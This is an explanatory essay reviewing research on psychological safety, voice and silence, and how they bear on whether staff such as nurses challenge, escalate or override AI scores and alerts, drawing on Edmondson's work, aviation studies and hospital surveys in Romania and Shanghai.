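# Psychological safety and the power of staff to challenge, escalate and override AI outputs

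## What psychological safety, escalation and override mean

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without being punished or humiliated. It matters for AI use because many organisations rely on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes. This works only if staff are willing to contradict the system and others take their objections seriously.

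An output is any score, recommendation, alert, draft, decision or action that an AI system produces for staff to act on. A hospital might use software to estimate, from vital signs and blood results, how likely each patient is to deteriorate. One night the software gives a man a low score, but his nurse sees that he is sweating and has become confused since her last round. If she tells a colleague or a doctor that the score looks wrong, she is challenging it. A challenge is any open questioning of an output, whether or not it changes the result. If she phones the doctor on call and hands the concern to him, she is escalating it. Escalation means passing a concern about an output or a system to someone with more authority or expertise. The hospital's rules may also allow her to set the score aside and begin the close observation that a high score would have triggered. This is an override,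 which means replacing, disregarding or stopping an output on one's own authority.

These acts overlap. The call to the doctor, for example, is both a challenge and an escalation. The nurse can also override the score without telling anyone or recording her disagreement, by ignoring it and checking on the patient every ten minutes. The patient is better off, but the people who maintain the software never learn that the score was wrong, and the next nurse may meet the same error in a similar patient. The organisation has a chance to prevent that only if someone challenges the score or escalates the concern.

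### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School gave the usual definition of psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999): "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members usually take this belief for granted and seldom discuss it.

The risk in question is social. In an interview for judicial staff, the Federal Judicial Center's *Transcript In Session 13*, Edmondson separated interpersonal risks from undue organisational ones, describing an interpersonal risk as anything that might make other people think less well of you. Software cannot take offence, so when the nurse disputes a score, the people who might think less of her are the doctor she may wake for nothing, the manager who chose the software, and the colleague who has relied on it all week.

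Edmondson measured the belief with seven statements, which team members rate on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The statements include that members can bring up problems and difficult issues, that it is hard to ask teammates for help, and that the team often holds a mistake against the person who made it. Agreeing with either of the last two lowers the score. None of the seven statements concerns formal authority or a machine. An employer can learn from a high score how members expect one another to behave, but not whether any of them is allowed to stop a system.

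Edmondson argues that psychological safety is a property of the team rather than the person, because teammates work under the same leader and conditions and have seen what happens to people who speak up, so their beliefs should converge. In her earlier research at a hospital, a nurse on one team said that you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team said that people who make mistakes get put on trial. The 1999 survey of 427 people in 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer measured this convergence with the intraclass correlation, which compares agreement within teams with differences between them and is near zero when teammates agree no more than strangers do. It was 0.39 for psychological safety, compared with 0.03 for internal motivation and 0.04 for job involvement, which are both individual matters.

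Later studies that use the scale do not always analyse it at the team level. *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up' behavior*, a survey that used the seven statements, analysed each nurse's answers separately and treated them as individual perceptions of the team. *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*, which used a Spanish version, dropped the statement that no one on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, because answers to it ran counter to answers to the rest. The researchers noted that respondents tend to read its wording as negative. A "psychological safety score" in a staff survey may therefore average individual perceptions or come from an altered scale, so it is worth checking how the score was produced.

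Psychological safety is easily confused with related ideas, especially trust. In the Washington Independent Review of Books' *An Interview with Amy C. Edmondson*, Edmondson says that trust is giving others the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is confidence that they will give it to you. Her 2004 chapter *Psychological Safety, Trust, and Learning in Organizations* adds that trust operates mainly between two people and concerns the long term, whereas psychological safety belongs to a group and concerns the immediate consequences of a particular act. The nurse may trust the doctor completely with her patients' lives and still expect him to snap at her if she rings him at three in the morning about a low score.

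Psychological safety is not the same as comfort. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* summarises an article in which Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, who teaches management at the school, list common misreadings of the term. People in a safe team expect to hear hard truths and may still find the debate unpleasant. Leaders need not accept every idea, and they can still hold people to account for poor work. For example, a hospital could encourage nurses to dispute scores and still raise concerns with a nurse who habitually does so without looking at the patient. Edmondson's 1999 paper similarly noted that the wish to stay on good terms can suppress disagreement in close-knit teams.

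Edmondson and Kerrissey also say that psychological safety does not protect employees from layoffs. This limit may matter more where AI is involved, because an employee who suspects that the system she is correcting will eventually replace her has a reason to keep quiet even among friendly teammates.

### Voice, silence and futility

In research on speaking up at work, voice means raising a work concern with someone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014), a review of the field, applies both terms to suggestions as well as concerns that employees could take to someone higher up. *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (Morrison, 2022) excludes complaints made only to peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. By that standard, the nurse who complains about the score only to a colleague has challenged it but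 has not used voice. Escalating the concern counts as voice, but overriding the score does so only if she reports the override.

Silence means withholding an idea or concern. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' displays of negative emotion affect employees, points out that people who rarely speak may have none to share. A manager who receives no complaints about an AI system therefore cannot tell whether its outputs are good, whether staff have missed the bad ones, or whether staff have noticed them and said nothing.

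People keep quiet for different reasons. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, separates silence caused by fear of the consequences from silence caused by resignation, where people would like to speak but believe it will change nothing, a belief called futility. The questionnaire in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, a Swedish study, listed "nothing would have changed anyway" and fear of negative consequences as separate reasons for having kept quiet. CIPD's *Employee voice*, from the British professional body for human resources, reports that some research finds futility the stronger deterrent.

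In her 1999 paper, Edmondson wrote that people are likely to reveal an error if they believe that the team will not reject them and that it can use the information. Only the first belief is psychological safety, so a team can treat everyone who reports a bad output kindly without getting any of those outputs fixed.

### From a wrong output to its correction

Correcting a wrong AI output takes five steps, and the error remains if any of them fails. Someone must notice that the output is wrong, judge the error worth raising, dare to raise it, and either have the authority to override the output or reach someone who does. Someone must then act to correct it.

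Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The nurse reads the low score, assumes the patient is fine and does not go to the bedside. She stays silent because she sees nothing to report, not because she is afraid, so reassurance from her team leader that all concerns are welcome would make no difference. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Confident advice from either source can therefore mislead people, though a machine can give a great deal of it. Better systems may even make automation bias more likely. At a workshop recorded in the National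 Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard worried that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves.

Remedies for inattention differ from remedies for fear. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, of interfaces that forced people to think before accepting a recommendation. These interfaces reduced overreliance compared with ones that only explained the recommendation, but participants liked them less.

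The second step fails when the person who has noticed the problem decides that it is too small to raise or that raising it is futile. The third fails when fear keeps the person silent, as when the nurse knows that the score is wrong and believes that a call could help, but does not make it. Psychological safety acts most directly on this third step. At the same workshop, Edmondson named oppressive hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative as the usual obstacles.

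Staff with the courage to challenge an AI system achieve little if they can neither stop it nor reach someone who can. Liu and colleagues observe that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody is authorised to pause the system or redirect a case. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told the workshop about people overseeing autonomous vehicles who had no means of intervening to prevent a crash. Escalation also depends on whether the person who receives the concern acts on it. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* reports that inquiries into failures of care have found that organisations often do not act on staff concerns until a disaster happens.

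The table uses invented figures to show how the steps combine, starting with 1,000 wrong scores from the software. Each chance applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. The second pair of columns changes only the chance that someone who wants to raise the matter dares to do so.

| Step | Chance | Cases left | Chance, safer team | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.6 | 600 | 0.6 | 600 |
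| Judges it worth raising | 0.8 | 480 | 0.8 | 480 |
| Dares to raise it | 0.5 | 240 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Has authority or reaches it | 0.9 | 216 | 0.9 | 389 |
| Someone acts | 0.7 | 151 | 0.7 | 272 |

The hospital corrects about 15% of the wrong scores at first and about 27% once the team is safer. Few other measures on the list could match that increase of four-fifths from a single change. But 728 errors remain uncorrected, including 400 that nobody noticed. Even perfect safety, with a chance of 1 at the third step, would raise the total only to about 30%. If nobody dared to raise anything, the total would be zero, however alert the nurses and responsive the doctors were. Safety can therefore matter a great deal, and in the extreme case be indispensable, without being enough on its own.

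Authority to override has a comparable effect in the same example. Suppose the team is as fearful as before, but the nurse can override the score herself, so the last two steps always succeed. The team then corrects 24% of the errors, nearly as many as the safer team did. With both changes, it corrects 43%.

In practice, the chances would not stay fixed. The safer team sends the doctors 1.8 times as many concerns, and if the doctors respond by acting on fewer than about 39% of them, down from 70%, the whole gain disappears. Getting an answer to one concern may also make the next seem more worth raising. Edmondson suggested that risks which go unpunished reinforce the sense of safety, although her survey, taken at one point in time, could not test this. The arithmetic also leaves out correct outputs that staff wrongly override, and a team that finds it easy to object may wrongly override more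 of them.

The third step is the contested one. In the interview about her book, Edmondson called psychological safety "a precondition" for effective teamwork and group decisions, though not the entire solution. She doubts that rules can create it. A company can oblige its staff to dissent, as she says McKinsey does, without making dissent feel possible. She and Kerrissey make the same argument about a Workplace Psychological Safety Act that the Rhode Island senate passed in 2024. But a rule that fails to make a team feel safe might still lead staff to override AI outputs. A nurse who has written authority to set a score aside, and legal protection if she does so in good faith, may do it even when she knows the colleagues watching will roll their eyes.

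Psychological safety may be necessary for override, merely helpful, or replaceable by legal protection and clear authority. If it is necessary, staff in fearful teams will seldom override AI outputs, however good their rules. If it is merely helpful, fearful teams with good rules will override wrong outputs more often than that, but less often than safe teams with the same rules. If it is replaceable, staff with legal protection and clear authority will override wrong outputs about as often in fearful teams as in safe ones.

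## What research on teams shows about speaking up

Research on psychological safety in work teams grew out of a study of medication errors in hospitals. In the early 1990s, Edmondson joined the Harvard researchers who were counting these errors. Trained nurses visited hospital units, asked staff what had gone wrong, and read patients' records for errors that nobody had mentioned. Edmondson's task was to find out whether units that worked well together made fewer errors.

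In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) reported that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, the opposite of what she had expected. Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors in a month and 80% are detected, while another makes 30 and only 30% are detected. The first records 16 errors and the second records 9, so the unit that made fewer errors looks nearly twice as dangerous.

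Descriptions of the units fit this explanation. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake there reported being "made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. But there were only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made, so the open units may have made more errors as well as admitting to more.

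Other researchers have treated the number of reported errors as a measure of harm. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe studied whether good working habits and a trusted leader might reduce reported medication errors, so they treated a low count as the good result. Either reading can be right, depending on the hospital. A manager who sees few reports of bad AI outputs likewise has difficulty telling whether there are few bad outputs or staff are not reporting them.

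### Fifty-one teams at a furniture manufacturer

Edmondson also used her 1999 survey, the source of the seven-statement scale, to test whether teams with more psychological safety learn more. She defined learning behaviour as seeking feedback, asking for help, sharing information, talking about errors and experimenting. Team members rated their own team's learning behaviour. She also asked two or three managers outside each team who received its work to rate that behaviour, and 135 managers replied.

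Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behaviour when team members rated the learning, and 0.60 when outside managers rated it. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures do not rise and fall together at all, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) Part of the gap probably arises because members rated both safety and learning, and people who are happy with a team tend to rate everything about it more highly. But the outside managers saw less of what went on inside the team, and their ratings of its learning and its performance were so similar, with a correlation of 0.81, that many of them may have been giving a single overall verdict.

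Speaking up is only a small part of this measure. Members rated seven statements about learning behaviour. One is that people often speak up to test assumptions, and another is about whether the team deals with differences of opinion privately. The other five cover activities such as gathering information from customers, improving work processes and inviting outsiders to meetings, so a team could score well on most of the statements without anyone contradicting a colleague.

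Safety also predicted how well the outside managers thought a team performed. But when Edmondson put safety and learning behaviour into the same analysis, only learning behaviour still predicted performance. We would expect this if safety improves a team's work only through what it leads members to do, such as raising objections.

The survey also came close to testing futility. Edmondson had predicted that teams would learn more if they also had confidence in their own ability, because revealing a problem is more worthwhile when the team can solve it. Once she accounted for safety, this confidence no longer predicted members' ratings of learning behaviour, although it still predicted outside managers' ratings. This doesn't show that futility hardly matters, because her three statements measured only confidence that the team could reach its goals. A team can have that confidence while knowing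 that head office ignores every complaint about the software.

After the survey, Edmondson went back to seven teams with very high or very low scores for learning. One of them, the Stain Team, often had two or three people doing the work of six because managers kept moving the others to different jobs. Its members still welcomed complaints from the next stage of production about drips. When they were unsure about a part, they asked colleagues outside the team to inspect it without naming the suspected fault, so that the second opinion would be independent.

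The Publications Team prepared brochures for dealers. One member complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". The team averaged 3.9 out of 7 for psychological safety, while two other teams with the same general task and similar support averaged 5.0 and 5.9, so the type of work cannot explain the difference. But Edmondson picked these teams for their extreme scores, so they illustrate her account rather than separately test it.

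In an earlier round of interviews, she met a product development team that doubted its assignment. Some members did not want to question it because they feared a reprimand from managers outside the team. If a company's executives have publicly committed themselves to an AI system, staff could feel the same fear even in a team whose members are kind to one another.

### What 136 samples add up to

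*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 117 studies, which contained 136 independent samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives the average correlation between psychological safety and several outcomes, corrected for imprecise questionnaires. This correction makes the figures somewhat larger than the raw ones.

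| Outcome | Samples of individuals | Correlation | Samples of groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 15 | 0.62 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 19 | 0.52 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 18 | 0.43 | 33 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.31 | none given | none given |
| Creativity | 10 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.29 |

Voice is the outcome closest to challenging an AI output, and its correlation with psychological safety is half that of learning behaviour. The definition of voice here is also mild, covering suggestions for improving current practices and policies. Suggesting a better layout for the ward's handover sheet takes less courage than telling a doctor that the score he is relying on is wrong. The average correlation does not show whether psychological safety matters more for the riskier act, or whether people would make the riskier objection whatever the atmosphere because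 a patient could die if they did not.

The larger correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Only 13% of the correlations in the meta-analysis came from two different sources, such as an employee who rated safety and a supervisor who rated performance. Effects were 27% larger when the same person supplied both measures at the same time than when the measures came from different sources on different dates. For individuals' task performance, the correlation was 0.40 with subjective ratings and 0.07 with objective measures such as course performance. The same correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favour stronger results. Frazier and colleagues still found moderate effects in studies with separate sources and dates, so shared sources and timing do not fully explain the relationship.

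The meta-analysis also shows why the effects of psychological safety are hard to separate from those of authority. People who had more autonomy in their work felt safer (0.47), as did those who were clear about their role (0.63). A nurse with a written right to set a score aside has both autonomy and a clear role. If she speaks up more than a nurse without that right, it may be because she feels safer, or the right may have made her both feel safer and speak up more.

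Frazier and colleagues tried to separate the effect of psychological safety from other influences on citizenship behaviour, meaning helpful conduct beyond the job description, in which they include voice. Safety and autonomy each explained 4% of the differences between people that the other did not. The quality of an employee's relationship with their manager explained 10% beyond what safety did, while safety explained 5% beyond what the relationship did. For this sort of conduct, safety looks like one of several influences of similar size.

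### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about what they did not tell their bosses. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an issue that mattered to them. Many had kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or supervisor, or about a problem in how the organisation worked. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for instance as troublemakers or complainers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. About a quarter said that speaking up would make no difference.

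The forty interviews show that the fears are ordinary, though they cannot show how common each reason for staying silent is in the workforce. People expect that a remark about software will lead someone they have to work with every day to treat them a little more coldly, but few expect to lose their job. A rule against retaliation does little to prevent that coldness.

Some silence involves no conscious weighing of costs at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study the rules about speaking up that people take for granted. They identified five:

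- The boss will take criticism of a practice personally, having designed it or chosen it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known influences could. People who hold them do not always feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) writes that employees absorb these beliefs from dealings with authority over time, which would make the beliefs slow to change. Staff may say nothing even to an approachable new manager, because they formed their beliefs under other managers or before their first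 job.

The second rule seems especially awkward for work with AI. The score is based on measurements, while the nurse has only an impression that the man looks worse than he did an hour ago. If she believes that only someone with data may object, she will defer to the score even when she has noticed something the software missed. An organisation could weaken this rule by stating that an unexplained worry is enough reason to call. The first rule may also apply, since a manager who bought the system may hear a complaint about its scores as criticism of the purchase.

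Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile seem to affect employees differently. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier results with new studies and found that voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back) are only weakly related, so an employee who often makes suggestions may also be withholding a good deal. Voice was more strongly related to the belief that one can make a difference, while silence was more strongly related to psychological safety.

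If that pattern holds for AI outputs, making a team safer should mainly lead staff to conceal fewer known errors. Whether they look for errors and propose changes would depend more on whether earlier reports had led to anything. The same pattern may also explain why the correlation between safety and voice in the meta-analysis is fairly modest. However, neither fear nor futility can be ranked as the stronger deterrent in general. Fear of a bad impression came first in the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, whereas futility came first in some of the research that CIPD reviewed. Which matters more probably depends on whether a workplace punishes complaints or ignores them.

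### Challenging the captain

Aviation is the closest precedent for this problem outside AI. A cockpit has a clear hierarchy, a mistake can kill everyone on board, and airlines have spent decades training junior crew to question their captains. If clear expectations and high stakes were enough to get people to speak up, aircrews would be among the first to do so.

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline. Respondents said they had stayed silent in about half of the situations where they thought they should have spoken up. Captains were silent least often. First officers and pursers (who lead the cabin crew) both work directly under the captain and were silent most often. Rank alone does not predict silence, because flight attendants, who are junior to pursers, were silent less often than pursers. The main reasons for silence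 were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the operation moving.

The survey relies on people's memories and on their own judgment of when they should have spoken. A crew member who never noticed a problem would not report staying silent about it. Others may have remembered the awkward occasions best, which would make silence look more common than it is.

*Safety Voice and Safety Listening during Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) used cockpit recordings instead of people's memories. The study coded 14,128 turns of conversation in transcripts from 172 accidents, recording whether someone raised a safety concern and how others responded. All the accidents involved a crash or serious damage to the aircraft, even though the crew had spoken up in all but two.

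The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. A first officer who mentions the fuel level once and then drops it counts as having spoken up in the recordings, though in a survey he might describe the next ten minutes as silence. The recordings also capture only what crew members said aloud, not the worries they kept to themselves. And because every transcript comes from an accident, the set leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up, the captain listened, and no accident happened. The recordings therefore cannot show how often speaking up prevents a disaster, but they do show that it is often not enough.

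Noort and colleagues found that the response to a concern helped to explain how much crews went on to say, so a captain who dismisses a first warning may not hear another. Power distance, the degree to which people in a country accept unequal power, also helped to explain how much crews said. Both speaking up and listening changed over the decades in which airlines introduced crew training, but only in countries with low power distance.

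In an organisation that uses AI, the captain's counterpart is the person who receives the objection, not the software. The doctor can ignore the nurse or snap at her when she objects, and so can a manager who has set a target for how quickly staff process the scores. Encouraging nurses to call would not change how doctors and managers respond.

### Does safety cause people to speak?

Almost all the figures above are correlations, which allow several explanations. Feeling safe may lead people to speak up. Speaking up without being punished may also make them feel safe, as Edmondson suggested in 1999. Or a good manager may cause both, by giving people clear roles and acting on what they say. Surveys that measure everything on one day cannot distinguish these possibilities.

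Experiments can provide better evidence, but psychological safety is difficult to create on demand. Edmondson doubted that laboratory groups could develop meaningful psychological safety, because beliefs about how colleagues will react take time to form and matter only when people have to keep working together. Researchers therefore have to run experiments inside real companies, where they can change what managers do and see whether employees' beliefs change.

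Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe ran a randomized trial, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, at a large healthcare company. They randomly assigned managers to groups and asked some groups to use regular one-to-one meetings to attend to each employee's individual needs. Psychological safety rose in those managers' teams. Because the assignment was random, the managers' existing qualities cannot easily explain the result.

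The trial is good evidence that managers can change psychological safety through fairly ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence that feeling safe leads employees to speak up. One-to-one meetings may also make employees clearer about their work, or let them raise problems privately that they would never mention in front of the team. If employees later spoke up more, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from feeling safe. The trial also relied on employees' own reports of how safe they felt, as nearly all research on the subject does.

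Any improvement in psychological safety may need upkeep. Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues that measured the same people's psychological safety twice, six weeks apart, and found a correlation of only 0.27 between the two measurements. Some of that instability will be noise in the questionnaire, but a hospital's January survey of its nurses may be out of date by the time new software arrives in June.

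### Can a team be too safe?

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, found that performance on routine tasks improved as psychological safety rose from low to moderate levels, then declined as it rose further. Most earlier research had looked at learning and creativity. They suggest that people who worry very little about the consequences of failure may take less care over dull work or spend time on unnecessary experiments. The decline was weaker in teams whose members felt jointly accountable for results.

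Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook, who judge an act by its results, were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high. Members of such a team can suggest something dishonest without fearing that anyone will think less of them. Psychological safety makes it easier for staff to say that a score is wrong, but it also makes it easier for them to suggest skipping a check.

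Edmondson usually answers such worries by saying that leaders can make a team safe and still hold it to high standards. The finding about joint accountability fits her answer fairly well, but it also partly supports the critics. It means that safety on its own can be harmful, and that a manager who works only on safety may make routine work worse.

Her 1999 paper had anticipated a weaker version of the criticism. It pointed out that learning behaviour takes time and might reduce efficiency in highly repetitive work, and that a team on a machine-paced assembly line would gain less from it than a team designing a new product. A later meta-analysis, *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, likewise concluded that safety may not be enough to stimulate learning where the task does not call for any. It reports that the association is weaker in less knowledge-intensive work, which does not show that safety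 does harm there.

Checking an AI system's outputs is mostly routine. A nurse may read 200 scores in a week and agree with 195 of them, and a psychologically safe team may well read them less carefully. The other five call for judgement and an awkward phone call, and psychological safety ought to help with those. An organisation could therefore notice fewer errors but report a larger share of the ones it notices. Eldor and colleagues did not study this kind of work, so their curve does not show which effect would be larger.

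### The word "precondition"

If psychological safety is a precondition for speaking up, there should be practically no teams in which people feel unsafe and speak up anyway. This is a much stronger claim than saying that safer teams speak up more, and correlations are a poor way to test it.

Dul (2015), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, set out a method for testing whether a condition, such as psychological safety, is necessary for an outcome, such as speaking up. The researcher plots each team as a point, with safety on the horizontal axis and speaking up on the vertical axis. If safety is necessary, the upper-left corner should be empty, because no team combines low safety with a lot of speaking up. The lower-right corner can be full, because safety may be necessary without being sufficient. *Questionable necessity effects of basic psychological needs at work*, a comment on a study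 that used the method, disputes that study's conclusion that certain psychological needs are necessary at work. The test can mislead because an ordinary correlation also leaves few teams in the upper-left corner, so a nearly empty corner may mean only that the two measures tend to rise together.

The correlation for voice in the meta-analysis suggests that many people speak up even when they feel less safe than average. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 implies that about 40% of people with below-average safety speak up more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For learning behaviour, with its correlation of 0.62, the figure would be about 29%. People with below-average safety aren't necessarily terrified, though, and there could still be a minimum level of safety that people need before they speak up. It would lie at the very bottom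 of the scale, where few of these studies may have had many respondents.

In the aviation studies, too, crew members who described fear of punishment and damaged relationships still said that they spoke up about half the time, and crews facing an accident nearly always said something. In Edmondson's hospital research, nurses in the punitive unit regarded speaking up as a last resort. With AI outputs, the worry is that staff who see it this way will speak up late. For example, a nurse who waits until she is certain that a score is wrong may not be certain until the patient has collapsed.

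Frazier and colleagues left open whether safety is necessary or sufficient for any of the outcomes they examined, and they recommended Dul's method for finding out. Of the studies described here, only the trial by Castro and colleagues assigned a change at random, and only the cockpit transcripts recorded people speaking up as it happened. The rest rely largely on what people say about themselves or their teams. Together, the studies suggest that psychological safety probably helps to a moderate degree, but they give little reason to think it is strictly necessary. None of them compared fearful teams that had clear authority to override with fearful teams that had none, so they don't show whether authority can substitute for safety.

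## What studies of staff who work with AI have found

In one hospital survey, nurses who felt safer were less inclined to override AI outputs. If the research on human teams carries over to AI, staff who feel safer should challenge outputs more, and this survey comes closest to testing that.

### The nurses in Timișoara

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was introducing AI tools unit by unit. One tool gave colour-coded scores for the risk that a patient would deteriorate, another reordered task lists by urgency, and a third suggested text for patients' records. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training in any of these tools.

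The nurses rated Edmondson's seven statements about psychological safety and answered questions about alert fatigue (numbness from seeing too many warnings), moral distress (the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it), mental workload, sleep and resilience. To measure intention to override, the researchers wrote eight scenarios in which an AI prompt appears. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and continue with her plan. Totals could range from 8 to 40. The average was 14.3, or a little under 2 on each five-point question, so most nurses did not expect to override much.

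Nurses who felt less psychologically safe tended to have a stronger intention to override, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of nurses with below-average safety would have an above-average intention to override, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the other questionnaires and for age, sex, education, shift and type of unit. With those adjustments, a safety score five points higher, on a scale from 7 to 35, went with an override score about one point lower. Alert fatigue had a stronger link with the intention to override. The average override score was 9.4 in the third of nurses with the least fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most.

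Clej and colleagues also found three clusters of nurses who had given similar answers about fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and safety.

| Group | Share of nurses | Reported strain | Psychological safety | Intention to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 26.8% | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |
| Balanced trust | 41.0% | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| AI-resistant | 32.2% | Highest | Lowest | Highest |

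The table makes the link look stronger than the correlation does because the researchers used psychological safety scores, among other measures, to sort the nurses into groups. The resistant nurses' low safety scores are therefore partly a result of the sorting.

The data also don't fully support the names of the groups. The researchers chose the names afterwards, based on each group's override intention and its answers to five questions about when it is appropriate to accept an AI output. They did not check whether the "over-trusting" nurses accepted bad advice. These nurses reported the least alert fatigue and distress, so they may have worked where the alerts were fewer or better. Clej and colleagues treat a high score on the five questions as a sign of balanced trust, yet the over-trusting group scored higher than the balanced one. The questions may instead have measured willingness to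 accept what the software recommends.

The survey suggests that psychological safety may soften the effect of alert fatigue on nurses' intention to override. Nurses with more fatigue reported more moral distress, and nurses with more distress were readier to override. This indirect route accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and override intention. Its strength was 0.142 among nurses whose psychological safety was one standard deviation (4.6 points) below average, and 0.041 among those one standard deviation above.

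The other two-thirds of the link was a direct link between fatigue and override intention, with a strength of 0.213. If safety leaves that part unchanged, the total link falls only from about 0.36 in the less safe group to 0.25 in the safer one, so nurses with more alert fatigue would still be more inclined to override alerts in the safer group. The paper reports a softening effect of −0.014 for each standard deviation of safety, but the two figures above imply about −0.05, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

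### Why safer nurses might dismiss fewer alerts

The survey measured how ready staff were to dismiss alerts but did not record whether the alerts were wrong. Its result is therefore not a measure of override precision (the share of overrides in which the output was wrong) or override recall (the share of wrong outputs that staff overrode), and it does not show that psychological safety fails to help staff correct AI. A ward that dismisses half its alerts may still accept more wrong ones than a ward that dismisses a fifth of them after looking at the patient.

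The direction of the error also matters. In the opening example, the software gives a low score to a man who is getting worse, and the nurse must wake a doctor to do much about it. In the Timișoara scenario, the software raises an alarm about a patient who seems fine. Closing the alert takes no courage because the nurse can do it without anyone noticing.

Staff may dismiss an alert instead of speaking up about it. A nurse who would feel foolish asking a colleague whether an alert makes sense can click it away. Clej and colleagues similarly suggest that overrides become reflexive or covert in teams with little psychological safety and more deliberate in teams with more. They could not test this because the hospital had no logs of alerts and overrides that they could match to the survey.

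Alternatively, the same bad conditions may cause both. A short-staffed ward with a harsh manager and many pop-ups will tend to have frightened and dismissive nurses. The researchers adjusted for workload and fatigue, but relied on the nurses' own reports of these from the same questionnaire.

### Feeling safe to question the software

Edmondson's statements are about teammates. A nurse may feel free to admit a drug error to teammates but still hesitate to contradict software her hospital has just bought. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted the idea to software in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. Their three statements were about whether nurses could use the software, question it or report concerns about it without fear of blame.

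One survey covered 162 triage nurses, who decide how urgently each new arrival needs care, at nine Shanghai hospitals that were piloting the same AI system. All the nurses had used the system for at least three months. The software analyses a patient's vital signs and description of the problem, then recommends one of four levels of urgency. The nurse makes the final decision and may override the recommendation.

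Nurses who felt safer had a better opinion of the system. The standardised coefficient was 0.40, similar to those for how well the system fitted their work (0.48) and how understandable its reasons were (0.39). A better opinion went with a stronger intention to keep using the system (0.63). Jiang and colleagues did not test a direct link between safety and that intention, but multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.25.

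They measured whether staff intended to use the system, not whether staff overrode its recommendations. A nurse who intends to use it every day might check each recommendation against the patient's condition or accept them all unchecked.

In both cities, nurses who felt safer were more positive about the AI. Perhaps people are more willing to use a tool when they know they may question it. Or contented staff may be more accepting in general, in which case a happy team could be more prone to automation bias. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, because each took all its measures from the same people on one occasion.

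The Shanghai data also raise doubts about whether this kind of safety is a property of teams. Nurses in the same hospital agreed about it no more than nurses in different hospitals did. The intraclass correlation was 0.000, compared with 0.39 among the teams in Edmondson's furniture factory. A hospital is not a team, but the triage desks were fairly small groups, averaging 18 respondents each. The statements may have measured each nurse's private expectations rather than a belief that colleagues shared.

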